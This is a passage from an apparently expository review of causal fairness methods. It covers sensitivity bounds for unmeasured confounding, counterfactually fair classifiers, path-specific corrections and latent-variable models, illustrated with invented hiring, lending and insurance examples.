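Here $\gamma$ is how much $H$ changes the chance of being hired among people of the same gender and strength. The imbalance $\lambda$ is the share of men with $H$ minus the share of women with $H$, among people of equal strength. Subtracting $B$ from the estimate and both ends of its confidence interval corrects for the confounder.

The second employer in that example hires with probability $0.8H + 0.08A$, so experience raises the chance of being hired by 0.8, yet the usual formula gives zero for the direct effect of gender. Among strong applicants, 60% of the men and 80% of the women have experience, an imbalance of −0.2. Among other applicants there is no imbalance. Half the women are strong, so the average imbalance is −0.1 and the bias is $0.8 \times (-0.1) = -0.08$. Subtracting this from zero gives a corrected effect of eight percentage points, which is the bonus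 this employer gives to men.

An auditor who has only the file doesn't know either number, but can calculate the corrected effect for several pairs. For a naive estimate of zero, the results in percentage points are:

| Effect of $H$ on hiring | Imbalance −0.05 | Imbalance −0.1 | Imbalance −0.2 | Imbalance +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1 | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| 0.4 | +2 | +4 | +8 | −4 |
| 0.8 | +4 | +8 | +16 | −8 |

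The sign of the imbalance determines whether the employer favours or penalises men. An auditor could have guessed the sign in this case, because men are often strong even without experience.

The recorded hiring rates also rule out some pairs. If experience adds 80 points to everyone's chances, someone without it has at most a 20% chance of being hired. Since the employer hires 64% of strong women, between 55% and 80% of them must have experience. With similar limits on the other three groups, the average imbalance must lie between −0.25 and +0.225, and the direct effect between −18 and +20 points.

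The total effect was already correct, so the correction also subtracts eight points from the effect through strength, leaving it at zero. The formula assumes that $H$ makes the same difference to men and women. If the difference varies with strength, the analyst has to multiply at each level of strength before averaging. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* extends such formulas to several mediators and to recorded confounders that the exposure affects.

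### Correlated errors and counterfactual fairness

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) looks for the most unfairness that a confounder of limited strength can cause in a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair. It uses additive-noise models, where each variable equals a function of its recorded causes plus an error term. The sensitive attribute does not affect the error terms, so a predictor that uses only these terms is counterfactually fair. But the analyst has to estimate them by subtracting the fitted model's prediction from each variable. If a latent confounder makes the error terms correlated, the fit can be wrong, and the estimated terms may still depend on the attribute.

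A small invented model of law school applicants shows how. Let $A$ be sex, with half the applicants in each group. Sex affects college grades $G$, and grades affect the admission test score $L$:

$$G = A + U_G, \qquad L = 0.5\,G + U_L .$$

Both error terms have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. An analyst who assumes that $\rho$ is zero regresses test scores on grades and gets a slope of $0.5 + 0.8\rho$ instead of 0.5. The estimated error term for the test is then

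$$L - (0.5 + 0.8\rho)\,G = U_L - 0.8\rho\, G .$$

This still contains grades, which depend on sex. Switching a person's sex from 0 to 1 therefore changes the supposedly fair prediction by $-0.8\rho$. If the analyst knows only that the correlation $\rho$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the change could be as large as 0.4 in either direction.

Kilbertus and colleagues carry out this kind of search for models with nonlinear relationships. The analyst sets the largest correlation allowed between any two error terms. With two error terms, the method tries a grid of correlations and refits the model for each. With more than two, it uses gradients to search the possible sets of correlations. They apply the method to the law school data and to data on staff of Britain's National Health Service, and plot the worst-case unfairness against the limit on the correlation. The plots also include baseline predictors,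 but the paper measures unfairness differently for these, so the heights of the curves are not comparable.

In the invented model, the problem arises because the graph has no arrow from sex to test score. The analyst could have avoided it by regressing test scores on both sex and grades. The estimated error term would then be $U_L - \rho\,U_G$, which sex does not affect, so the predictor would be fair whatever the correlation. The same is true of any additive-noise model if the attribute is independent of the error terms, every variable has an arrow from the attribute, and the regressions are flexible enough. Predictors of this kind are therefore most at risk from missing arrows and from hidden causes of the attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues allow confounding only between covariates, so their analysis leaves out hidden causes of the attribute.

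### A limit on the odds

For hidden causes of the attribute, the usual choice is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Among applicants with recorded covariates $z$, let $\pi(z)$ be the share who are men, and let $\pi(z,u)$ be the share among those who also have a hidden characteristic $u$. The model assumes that

$$\frac1\Gamma \;\le\; \frac{\pi(z,u)}{1-\pi(z,u)} \bigg/ \frac{\pi(z)}{1-\pi(z)} \;\le\; \Gamma .$$

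The analyst chooses $\Gamma$, which is at least 1. If $\Gamma$ is 1, the hidden characteristic is unrelated to gender, so there is no confounding. If $\Gamma$ is 2, learning the characteristic can at most double or halve the odds that an applicant is a man. Someone who was equally likely to be a man or a woman would then be between 33% and 67% likely to be a man. By Bayes' rule, no hidden characteristic is then more than twice as common in one gender as in the other.

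Consider again the classifier that hires strong men with probability 0.6, other men with 0.3, and 14% of all women. Suppose 60% of the men are strong and $\Gamma$ is 2. Of the women, the share who would have been strong as men must be at least half the men's 60%, or 30%. The share who would not have been strong must be at least half the men's 40%, or 20%. So between 30% and 80% of the women would have been strong as men, and the classifier would have hired between 39% and 54% of them. The total effect of gender among the women is therefore between 25 and 40 percentage points. Other values of $\Gamma$ give these results:

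| $\Gamma$ | Women who would be strong as men | Total effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 34 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 73% | 28 to 38 |
| 2 | 30% to 80% | 25 to 40 |
| 3 | 20% to 87% | 22 to 42 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 16 to 46 |

Other models use the same idea but limit a different quantity. Rosenbaum's model compares the odds of two people with the same record, and $f$-sensitivity models limit an average departure from ignorability instead of the largest one. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) groups all of these into one class, in which $\Gamma$ controls the width of the interval.

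### Bounds for three kinds of hidden cause

Schröder and colleagues apply a generalised form of the marginal sensitivity model to fairness. Their framework allows the attribute to share hidden causes with the outcome, with a mediator and with a recorded covariate. It divides the gap between two groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious effect, which is the part the attribute does not cause. In the hiring example, the spurious effect is the difference between men's hiring rate and the rate women would have if they were men.

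The direct and indirect effects involve nested counterfactuals such as $Y(1, M(0))$, the decision for someone whose gender is male but whose strength is what it would have been as a woman. Sensitivity models deal with one setting of the attribute at a time and can't bound such a quantity directly, so Schröder and colleagues break it into parts.

1. They express a group's counterfactual outcome through the whole population. If everyone were male, the overall hiring rate would be a mixture of the men's actual rate and the rate the women would have had. Hence
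$$P(Y(1){=}1 \mid A{=}0) = \frac{P(Y(1){=}1) - P(A{=}1)\,P(Y{=}1\mid A{=}1)}{P(A{=}0)} .$$
2. They split the population term for a nested counterfactual into factors with a single setting each:
$$P(Y(1,M(0)){=}1)=\sum_{z,m} P(Y(1,m){=}1 \mid z,m)\,P(M(0){=}m\mid z)\,P(z).$$
3. They bound the first factor using a limit $\Gamma_Y$ for the outcome and the second using a limit $\Gamma_M$ for the mediator.
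4. They put the largest and smallest possible values back into the expression for the effect.

The classifier above shows how steps 1 and 3 work when half the applicants are men and $\Gamma_M$ is 2. To learn how many of all applicants would be strong as men, the analyst reweights the men's records. The model allows weights between

$$\pi + \frac{1-\pi}{\Gamma_M} = 0.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi + (1-\pi)\,\Gamma_M = 1.5,$$

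and they must average 1. Giving strong men the lowest weight puts the share at $0.75 \times 0.6$, or 45%. Giving the other men the lowest weight puts it at $1 - 0.75 \times 0.4$, or 70%. The classifier would therefore hire between 43.5% and 51% of all applicants if they were men. The actual men account for 24 points of this, since they are half the applicants and 48% of them get the job. The women account for the remaining 19.5 to 27 points, and dividing by their half share gives 39% to 54%, as before.

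The published formulas depend on the order of the mediator's values. The "upper" version shifts weight towards higher values, which gives the largest hiring rate only if higher values lead to higher predictions. If they don't, the analyst should renumber the values.

Schröder and colleagues describe their bounds as the tightest possible under the sensitivity model. The bounds do not depend on the form of the equations or the number of hidden variables. But step 2 is valid only if no hidden variable affects two mediators, or a mediator and the outcome. The bounds therefore do not cover the unrecorded health condition that affected both strength and number of children, however large $\Gamma$ is. They also do not apply to Berkeley admissions, where the suspected factor influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. Bhadane and colleagues note that the framework allows only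 confounding that affects the sensitive attribute.

### Training against the worst case

The same bounds can guide the training of a classifier. Its predictions depend only on recorded inputs, so the limit $\Gamma_Y$ drops out, and the analyst needs only $\Gamma_M$. Schröder and colleagues first estimate how the attribute depends on the covariates, and how the mediator depends on both. They then look for classifier parameters $\theta$ that minimise the prediction error, subject to

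$$\max\{\,|E_k^+(\theta)|,\; |E_k^-(\theta)|\,\} \le \tau_k ,$$

where $E_k^+$ and $E_k^-$ are the upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect or spurious effect, and $\tau_k$ is the largest effect the analyst will tolerate. In each round of training, the algorithm computes the bounds, adds a penalty for any that exceed the tolerance, and adjusts the classifier. It increases the penalty until the classifier meets all three constraints.

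They compared three neural networks of the same design. The standard network only minimised prediction error, the naive fair one also limited the effects but assumed no hidden confounding, and the robust one limited their worst case. The table shows the average bounds over five runs on one of the synthetic datasets. The last column gives the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

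| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
| Naive fair | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

Both fair models clearly improve on the standard one, but the advantage of the robust model over the naive one is weak evidence that allowing for confounding helped. The naive model's direct effect varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, as large as the difference between the two models. Its target was an effect of at most 0.02, which it missed on average even under its own assumption of no confounding, because the estimate that assumes no confounding always lies within the bounds. Moreover, the hidden variable in this dataset does not distort an audit of predictions, because it affects only the attribute and the recorded outcome.

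The experiments also tested only weak confounding. Schröder and colleagues vary the "confounding level" from 1 to 4, but this number is the average of the hidden variable. The variable's standard deviation stays at about 0.14 at every level, so people barely differ in it. A person one standard deviation above the average has only about 13% lower odds of belonging to group 1.

The robust model was sometimes much less accurate than the naive model. The table shows level 2, where the robust model did best. At level 3 its ranking accuracy fell to 0.52, compared with 0.80 for the naive model, and at level 4 it was 0.58, compared with 0.75. Such low accuracy can itself limit unfairness, because a classifier that hardly distinguishes between people gives them similar predictions.

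The real-world test used the US Survey of Prison Inmates to predict the length of drug offenders' sentences of up to a year. Race, coded as white or non-white, was the sensitive attribute, and the severity of earlier sentences was the mediator. Schröder and colleagues treated citizenship and the imprisonment of family members as the unobserved confounders. They set $\Gamma$ to 2 and the tolerance for all three effects to zero. The standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the robust model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Raising $\Gamma$ from 1 to 4 during training increased the prediction error only slightly.

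Similar average sentences don't show that the method handled hidden confounding. The three effects add up to the whole gap between the groups, so a model that reduces all of them to zero must give both groups the same average sentence. A method with no causal model could do this too by requiring equal averages. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the test cannot show whether the robust model's effects are smaller.

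The guarantee also covers only averages within groups, so it does not protect each individual. The classifier trained on the second employer's records has an average direct effect of zero among women, although it favours strong women over strong men by eight points and puts the other women eight points behind the other men. Schröder and colleagues say that their framework focuses on group-level fairness. An appendix extends it to "path-specific individual fairness", but this requires only that the average effect be zero among people with the same covariates. In the hiring example, the average is taken over everyone with the same qualifications, whatever their strength or number of children.

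### Risk scores, error rates and individual effects

Other researchers assume a limit on the strength of hidden factors to answer related questions. For example, a bank knows who repaid only among the applicants it approved. If loan officers reacted to something they did not record, the rejected applicants may be riskier than approved applicants with identical files. This hidden factor links the approval decision to repayment, and it can exist whether or not anyone discriminated.

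In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) assume a limit on how far the average outcome can differ between selected and unselected people with the same covariates. This gives bounds on predicted risk and on measures of an algorithm's accuracy. Suppose 10% of approved applicants with a certain file default, and the analyst assumes that rejected applicants with that file default at between one and two times that rate. If the bank approved 60% of the men with this file, the default rate among all such men is between 10% and 14%. If it approved 30% of the women with this file, the interval for them is 10% to 17%. The same assumption leaves more uncertainty about the group that the bank rejected more often, which a single risk score for each group would hide.

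Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, study faults in the data that can distort non-causal fairness measures as well. They consider three:

- The recorded outcome is only a proxy, such as performance reviews in place of the quality of someone's work.
- The data omit part of the population.
- Another policy of the firm affects the outcome, as when a lender's interest rates influence who repays.

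Each of the 14 standard fairness datasets they examined had at least one of the three faults, and about 60% had all three. They then trained classifiers on these datasets and computed the worst unfairness possible for a given amount of each fault. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, a classifier trained on the Adult data to have equal error rates for both groups could have the largest possible difference between those rates.

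Small faults can do so much damage because they may all fall in one group. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 100 belong to a minority, and 5% of the labels are wrong. If all 50 wrong labels belong to minority borrowers, half of that group's recorded outcomes are false, and comparing the groups' error rates is pointless. Demographic parity, the most robust measure in the study, compares only the rates of favourable predictions, so wrong labels don't affect it. Predictive parity, which requires favourable predictions to be correct equally often in each group, was the least robust.

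These results are worst cases, and assumptions about where the errors lie can narrow them considerably. In data on reoffending, for instance, it matters whether the errors come from crimes the police never detected or from false convictions. Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to begin with few assumptions and add others one at a time, to see which ones most affect the result. Their method can also bound the probability that a prediction would differ under the two values of the attribute, which is the probability of individual unfairness when every pathway counts as unfair.

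*Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2023) comes closest to a statement about one person. Its method uses the marginal sensitivity model to produce a set of values that contains a new individual's treatment effect with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It also gives the strength of confounding needed to explain away the evidence of an effect on that person.

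The 90% guarantee for individual effects is an average over people. The set contains the true effect for at least 90% of people drawn at random, but it may fail for everyone in a small minority. The sets are also coarse when the decision is yes or no. For a woman the employer rejected, being a man would either have changed the decision or not, so her effect is 1 or 0. A set containing both values is useless, and a set containing only 0 may be one of the 10% that are wrong. The method also deals with the whole effect of a treatment, so it can't separate fair pathways from unfair ones.

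### Choosing the strength

In every sensitivity framework, the analyst has to decide how much confounding to allow, as *Applying Informal Benchmarking to the f-Sensitivity Model* (2026) points out. When nothing is known about the confounder, Schröder and colleagues suggest increasing $\Gamma$ until the interval includes zero. If the classifier in the table above hired 39% of the women instead of 14%, the estimated effect would be 9 points without confounding and 3 to 13 points at $\Gamma = 1.5$. The interval would reach zero at $\Gamma = 2$.

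To judge whether a factor of 2 is large, the analyst can treat a recorded covariate as if it were hidden and measure how strongly it is related to the attribute. Suppose half the applicants with a given level of qualifications are men, but the share is 60% among those with a forklift licence and 40% among those without one. Learning whether an applicant has the licence changes the odds that the applicant is a man by a factor of 1.5. A hidden factor related to gender as strongly as the licence would leave an effect of at least 3 points. To explain the effect away, a hidden factor would have to move the share of men from 50% to 67%.

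This comparison concerns only the link between the hidden factor and gender. $\Gamma$ does not limit the factor's influence on strength, so the bounds cover the worst case. The licence may have nothing to do with strength, in which case hiding it would cause no bias. The two-number formula accounts for both links, but the analyst must then justify two unknown numbers.

A rare characteristic can require a large $\Gamma$ even when it has little effect on averages. Suppose half of all applicants are men, 2% are army veterans, and 95% of the veterans are men. Learning that an applicant is a veteran multiplies the odds that the applicant is a man by 19, so $\Gamma$ would have to be at least 19, although veterans are less than 4% of the men. An $f$-sensitivity model suits this case better because it limits the average departure from ignorability.

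Leaving out covariates one at a time can also make them look weaker than they are. If a file contains both years of warehouse work and years of manual work, dropping either one changes little, because the other carries much of the same information. An analyst worried about physical experience in general should drop both together.

The deeper objection is that a hidden variable need not resemble any recorded one. Employers record what is easy to put on a form, and an interviewer's impression may matter more than all of it. The same problem affects the comparison with diabetes in the Paxlovid study, because doctors can see that a patient is frail, and nothing in the data shows that frailty influences their decisions less than diabetes does. A benchmark makes an unfamiliar number easier to interpret, but it does not limit how strong the confounder can be.

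Recording more covariates doesn't always help either. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, show that covariates closely tied to the exposure can make an estimate more sensitive to the confounding that remains. In a linear regression, the bias is proportional to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde A, \tilde H)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde A)},$$

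where $\tilde A$ and $\tilde H$ are the parts of the attribute and the hidden variable that the covariates do not predict. Suppose neighbourhood and school predict 90% of the variation in race. Only a tenth of the variation is left to estimate the effect from, and the same remaining covariance causes ten times as much bias. This matters for fairness audits because the variables that analysts most want to adjust for are often close proxies for race.

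When a result holds across a range of confounder strengths, the report of it should therefore explain what those strengths mean. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) estimates the harm along a forbidden direct pathway from sex at 0.204, with a 95% interval from 0.189 to 0.221. As the assumed confounding rises from 0 to 1.5, the lower limit never falls below 0.172, far above the compliance threshold of 0.05. The paper concludes that the violation is robust to modest confounding. But the lower limit drops by only about a tenth, so even the strongest confounder considered has little effect on the estimate. A regulator would need to know how that confounder compares with a recorded covariate, and how strong a confounder would have to be to bring the limit below 0.05.

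Some recent work replaces the limit on the confounder's strength with a probability. Kim, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Bounds*, calculate the probability that a black-box model is counterfactually fair, using a prior that assigns a weight to each causal model compatible with the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* similarly interprets its 95% intervals as the range that contains the fairness measure for 95% of the compatible models. A probability is easier to act on than an interval from −0.4 to 0.6. But all the compatible models fit the data equally well, so two analysts who weight them differently can get different probabilities, and collecting more data of the same kind won't necessarily bring their results closer together.

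## Classifiers that are fair by construction, and attempts to reconstruct the hidden variable

Analysts can use bounds and sensitivity models to estimate how unfair a classifier might be. They can also avoid needing that estimate by restricting the classifier to inputs that the sensitive attribute cannot change.

### Using only features the attribute does not cause

Let $W$ be the recorded features that the attribute does not cause, and let $W(a)$ be the values they would take if the attribute were set to $a$. Changing the attribute cannot change something it does not cause, so $W(0) = W(1)$ for every person. A classifier $h$ that uses only $W$ therefore gives

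$$h\big(W(0)\big) = h\big(W(1)\big)$$

for every person, and the probability of individual unfairness is zero. Kusner and colleagues state a version of this as their first lemma.

The proof does not assume ignorability, because it does not depend on how the features are distributed in each group. In an earlier example, family wealth influenced both political belief and choice of university. If a conservative candidate had been a liberal, the family would have been just as rich and the candidate would have gone to the same university. A classifier that uses only university would therefore have made the same decision, even though university and belief are associated. The guarantee also holds when there is selection into the data, because it applies to each person separately.

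The same argument works for chosen pathways. In the hiring graph, the unfair pathways are the direct one and the one through number of children ($D$). If a classifier uses only qualifications and strength, then

$$Y_0 = h\big(Q, M(0)\big) = Y_\pi .$$

This holds even if an unrecorded health condition affects both strength and $D$. In general, the analyst has to drop every input that lies on an unfair pathway. If the number of children also affected strength, and the analyst considered that route unfair, the classifier could not use strength either.

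Dropping only the attribute is not enough, and can make a fair predictor unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of people's cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let $X = A + U$ be the preference for red cars, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggressiveness, and suppose that expected accidents equal $U$. An insurer that knows both $X$ and $A$ can calculate $U = X - A$ and set its prices by it. If half the drivers belong to each race and $U$ has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction from $X$ alone rises by 0.8 for each unit of $X$. An insurer that ignores race would therefore charge a driver from the race that prefers red cars 0.8 units more than an equally aggressive driver from the other race.

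### What the guarantee costs

Restricting the inputs usually reduces accuracy, because much of what employers, lenders and colleges record may depend on the attribute. Kusner and colleagues wanted to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students from their college grades and admission test scores. They believed race and sex influenced both, which left no features to use. *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also says that disregarding everything the attribute affects notably reduces performance.

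A linear model from Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, shows where the accuracy goes. Half the people are men ($A=1$), and gender affects a mediator and an outcome:

$$M = \beta A + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Y = \alpha A + \gamma M + \varepsilon_Y .$$

A predictor that can use neither gender nor the mediator has to predict the same average for everyone. Compared with the best unrestricted predictor, this raises the mean squared error by

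$$\frac{(\alpha + \beta\gamma)^2}{4} + \gamma^2 \sigma_M^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon_M$. The first term comes from the gap between men and women, which the restriction is meant to remove. The second comes from differences in the mediator that gender did not cause. If $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma_M$ all equal 1, each term is 1, so half of the extra error does nothing for fairness.

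Plečko and Bareinboim analyzed US census data on the salaries of government employees. They found that removing the effect of gender through family status, education and work lowered accuracy more than removing the direct effect did. Removing the direct effect reduced the pay gap the most relative to the accuracy lost. Their estimates assume no hidden confounding.

Outcomes can also still differ between groups. Suppose 60% of conservative candidates and 40% of liberal candidates went to a selective university because of their families' wealth. A classifier that hires exactly these graduates hires the two groups at these rates, although no candidate's result depends on their politics. Someone who finds this unfair is objecting to the influence of family wealth, which this criterion does not restrict.

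The guarantee also depends on knowing which features the attribute causes. Belief and university could be associated because belief influences the choice of university, because university influences belief, or because wealth influences both. If the first explanation is true, the classifier must not use university. But we cannot distinguish the three explanations using data on belief and university alone. Data on more variables may help, but does not always show which explanation is correct.

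Su and colleagues sort features by whether the attribute affects them, but they note that even one reversed arrow between two other features can put a feature in the wrong class. Li and colleagues keep all the features and train against the worst case over every set of direct causes the attribute might have. But these sets contain only recorded variables, and their criterion compares the distribution of predictions across the population rather than each person's two predictions.

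An analyst who is unsure whether the protected attribute causes a feature should drop the feature, because keeping it would break the fairness guarantee if the attribute does cause it, and dropping it unnecessarily only reduces accuracy. Timing is often better evidence about causation than an independence test. For example, a child's sex cannot have affected education the parents completed before the child was conceived.

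### Kusner's three levels

The proof also covers unrecorded variables that the attribute does not cause, so a classifier can use them if someone can work out their values. The insurer did this by calculating $X - A$. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumptions. Level 1 uses only recorded features that the attribute does not cause.

At Level 2, the analyst assumes that certain latent variables exist. For the law students, Kusner and colleagues assume that unrecorded knowledge $K$ influences college grades, test scores and first-year grades, and that it has the same normal distribution in every group. A program works out which values of $K$ are plausible given a student's record, and the predictor uses those values.

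Level 3 uses the additive-noise models introduced earlier. Kusner and colleagues regress college grades and test scores on race and sex, then use the residuals, which measure how far each student's results are above or below the prediction for their race and sex. The error terms may be correlated with one another but must be independent of race and sex.

The prediction error was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 at Level 2 and 0.918 at Level 3. Kusner and colleagues simulated students from the Level 2 model to show that the two ordinary predictors were unfair, so this test assumes that the model is true.

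Both levels can fail if the attribute shares a hidden cause with the features. Suppose that $X = \beta A + U$, and that a hidden cause makes the average of $U$ higher by $\delta$ in group 1. The regression coefficient on $A$ is then $\beta + \delta$, so the residual is $X - (\beta+\delta)A$, apart from a constant. If a person's attribute changed from 0 to 1, $X$ would rise by $\beta$ and the residual would fall by $\delta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the attribute does not cause $X$, so a classifier could use $X$ fairly without correction, and replacing $X$ with the residual makes the classifier unfair. Comparing the groups' average residuals would not reveal the problem, because the regression makes these averages equal.

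*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also adopts Level 2. It uses the average plausible value of a student's latent knowledge as a stand-in for the true value. The model assumes that knowledge is the only reason college grades and test scores are correlated among students of the same race and sex. If motivation also influences both, the stand-in mixes knowledge with motivation.

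### Recomputing features along the unfair pathways

Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness (PSCF) removes only the unfair part of each feature. It first trains a model on all the inputs. For someone whose attribute differs from the baseline, PSCF infers that person's noise terms and recomputes the affected features with the attribute set to the baseline along the unfair pathways. The model then predicts from the corrected record. Nabi and Shpitser's method instead averages over the affected features, which discards information specific to the person.

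Consider an employer that records years of experience $E$ and the score $T$ on a strength test:

$$E = 5 + 2A + U_E, \qquad T = 40 + 10A + 2E + U_T .$$

Women are the baseline. Men have two more years of experience on average because women take more career breaks, and the analyst considers any advantage from this unfair, as well as any direct effect of gender. Men's ten extra points on the test are fair because the job needs strength. For a man with nine years of experience and a score of 75, the calculation is:

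1. His noise terms are $U_E = 9 - 5 - 2 = 2$ and $U_T = 75 - 40 - 10 - 18 = 7$.
2. Without the unfair advantage, his experience would be $5 + 2 = 7$ years.
3. His score would then be $40 + 10 + 2\times 7 + 7 = 71$.

The model receives a record with gender set to female, seven years of experience and a score of 71. The man loses the four points that came from his two extra years of experience but keeps the ten that the analyst considers fair.

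Now suppose that physical fitness, which nobody recorded, helps people both to stay in work and to do well on the test. The noise terms are then correlated. Let $U_T = 3U_E + V$, where $V$ is independent of gender and $U_E$. Substituting $U_E = E - 5 - 2A$ into the equation for the score gives

$$T = 25 + 4A + 5E + V .$$

A regression of scores on gender and experience gives these coefficients, with five points for each year of experience, although the true figure is two. For the same man, $V = 75 - 25 - 4 - 45 = 1$, and the recomputed score is $25 + 4 + 5\times 7 + 1 = 65$. The correct value is still 71, so if the pass mark were 70, the faulty correction would fail a man who should pass. Every man loses six points too many, and a larger sample would not reduce the error.

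Checking the estimated noise terms would not reveal the error, because they are independent of gender and of each other. But the error would disappear if the analyst considered every pathway unfair. The total effect of gender on the score is 14 points under either set of coefficients, so both would give the man a score of 61. The hidden cause only affects how the regression divides the 14 points between the pathways.

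Chiappa addresses a different problem, where the assumed equations have the wrong form. If the true equation for a feature has a nonlinear term that the model lacks, the missing term ends up in the estimated noise and makes that noise depend on gender. PSCF therefore adds a latent variable for each feature that needs correction, and penalises differences in its distribution between men and women. On the Adult income data, accuracy fell from 81.2% without the penalty to about 78% when the distributions looked similar.

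This penalty cannot correct the error in the fitness example, where the estimated noise is already independent of gender. It can even add error if a hidden cause of the attribute makes the true noise differ between groups. Kusner and colleagues criticise an older method on related grounds, saying that forcing latent variables to have similar distributions across groups is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

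### Neural networks that learn the latent variable

For nonlinear relationships, PSCF uses a variational autoencoder. An encoder network maps each record to a distribution over plausible values of a latent variable $Z$, and a decoder network approximately reconstructs the record from $Z$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the distribution of $Z$ close to a simple one, usually a normal distribution. Researchers who use such networks to adjust for hidden confounding need $Z$ to capture the confounder well enough to estimate causal effects correctly.

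Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, use this approach to estimate how a sensitive attribute affected past decisions and their outcomes. They treat the recorded features as noisy proxies for the confounders and assume that $Z$ is independent of the attribute. They argue that the model can still represent socioeconomic status, because $Z$ can capture the part of status that is not based on the attribute, and the network can combine $Z$ with the attribute. But the network then treats the difference in status between racial groups as an effect of race. If a hidden cause such as birthplace produced some of that difference, the estimated effect of race is wrong.

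They tested the method on data about premature infants, with simulated outcomes. The mother's race was the attribute, and birth weight was the hidden confounder. They also removed the features most strongly correlated with birth weight. The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimated effect of race on the outcome.

| Proxies removed | Ordinary network | Causal autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
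| None | 3.28 | 2.78 |
| Head size | 3.42 | 3.25 |
| Head size and weeks premature | 4.30 | 3.95 |

The autoencoder was more accurate each time, but removing the two best proxies raised its error by 42%. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some proxy for every confounder, and that an analyst who does not know one is missing might make unfair inferences.

DCEVAE, which Hyemi Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses two latent variables, one for features that the attribute affects and one for features that are only correlated with it. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) object that the data do not determine the latent variables in DCEVAE and similar methods. They add that these variables may remain correlated with the attribute and that the methods have no theoretical guarantee of counterfactual fairness.

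Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested the causal effect variational autoencoder, the model that Madras and colleagues extend, on data with known effects. When all relationships were linear and all variables normal, a linear version with one latent dimension gave the correct effect, and Rissanen and Marttinen prove that it always does so with unlimited data and perfect training. With one more latent dimension than necessary, some training runs fitted the data equally well but gave the wrong effect, though this was rare with random starting values. When the true confounder was binary and the model assumed a normal one, the estimates did not converge to the correct effect.

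A more practical problem arises when the proxies are correlated for reasons other than the confounder. Rissanen and Marttinen added a copy of each proxy to the linear data. The network could then improve its score more by reproducing the proxies than by representing the confounder, so $Z$ became a summary of the proxies. The estimated effect was the same as from adjusting for the proxies directly, which leaves some confounding in place. The same happened with a version of the infant data.

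Giving less weight to reproducing the proxies sometimes helped. With images as proxies, a weight of 0.05 gave almost exactly the right answer, but weights of 0.1 and 0.01 did not. An analyst with real data would not know which weight to choose.

These experiments concern average effects. Individual fairness also depends on how each person's potential outcomes are paired, which the data do not determine. Adding a latent variable does not solve this, because infinitely many latent variables fit the same data but give different counterfactuals, as *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out.

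Ma and colleagues use additional assumptions to narrow each person's counterfactual mediator to two possible values. For example, a woman at the 80th percentile of strength among women would have been at either the 80th or the 20th percentile among men. They assume that there is a single mediator, that it always rises or always falls with one noise term, and that the attribute and mediator share no hidden cause once the analyst adjusts for recorded covariates. A hidden cause may still link the covariates to the attribute. Their method trains several networks to generate counterfactual mediators, then penalises the classifier for the largest change in prediction that any of these counterfactuals produces.

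Taken literally, this worst case is very restrictive. The woman's prediction would have to equal the predictions for men at both the 80th and 20th percentiles, so those two men would have to receive the same prediction. Among men with the same covariates, the strongest and the weakest would be equally likely to get the job. Ruling out the reversed match is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how strength works that the data cannot confirm. Ma and colleagues say in the final version of the paper that without such assumptions counterfactual fairness "can not be reliably fulfilled, even with infinite data".

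*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) tries to correct earlier methods that generate counterfactuals only partly consistent with the causal graph and use penalties that only approximate the definition of fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness on Graphs* (Ling, 2025) studies graph data and reports theoretical and experimental evidence that its method can identify hidden confounders. Any such result has to restrict how the confounder produces the data, because otherwise several latent variables would fit equally well.

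### When proxies identify an effect

Proximal causal inference uses proxies of a hidden confounder to calculate an effect exactly under stated assumptions. Suppose that unrecorded experience $H$ influences an applicant's strength $M$ and a manager's rating $Y$, but that strength has no effect on the rating. The file contains two proxies for experience: a former employer's reference $P_1$ and a practical test $P_2$. Let

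$$M = H + e_M, \quad P_1 = H + e_1, \quad P_2 = H + e_2, \quad Y = 2H,$$

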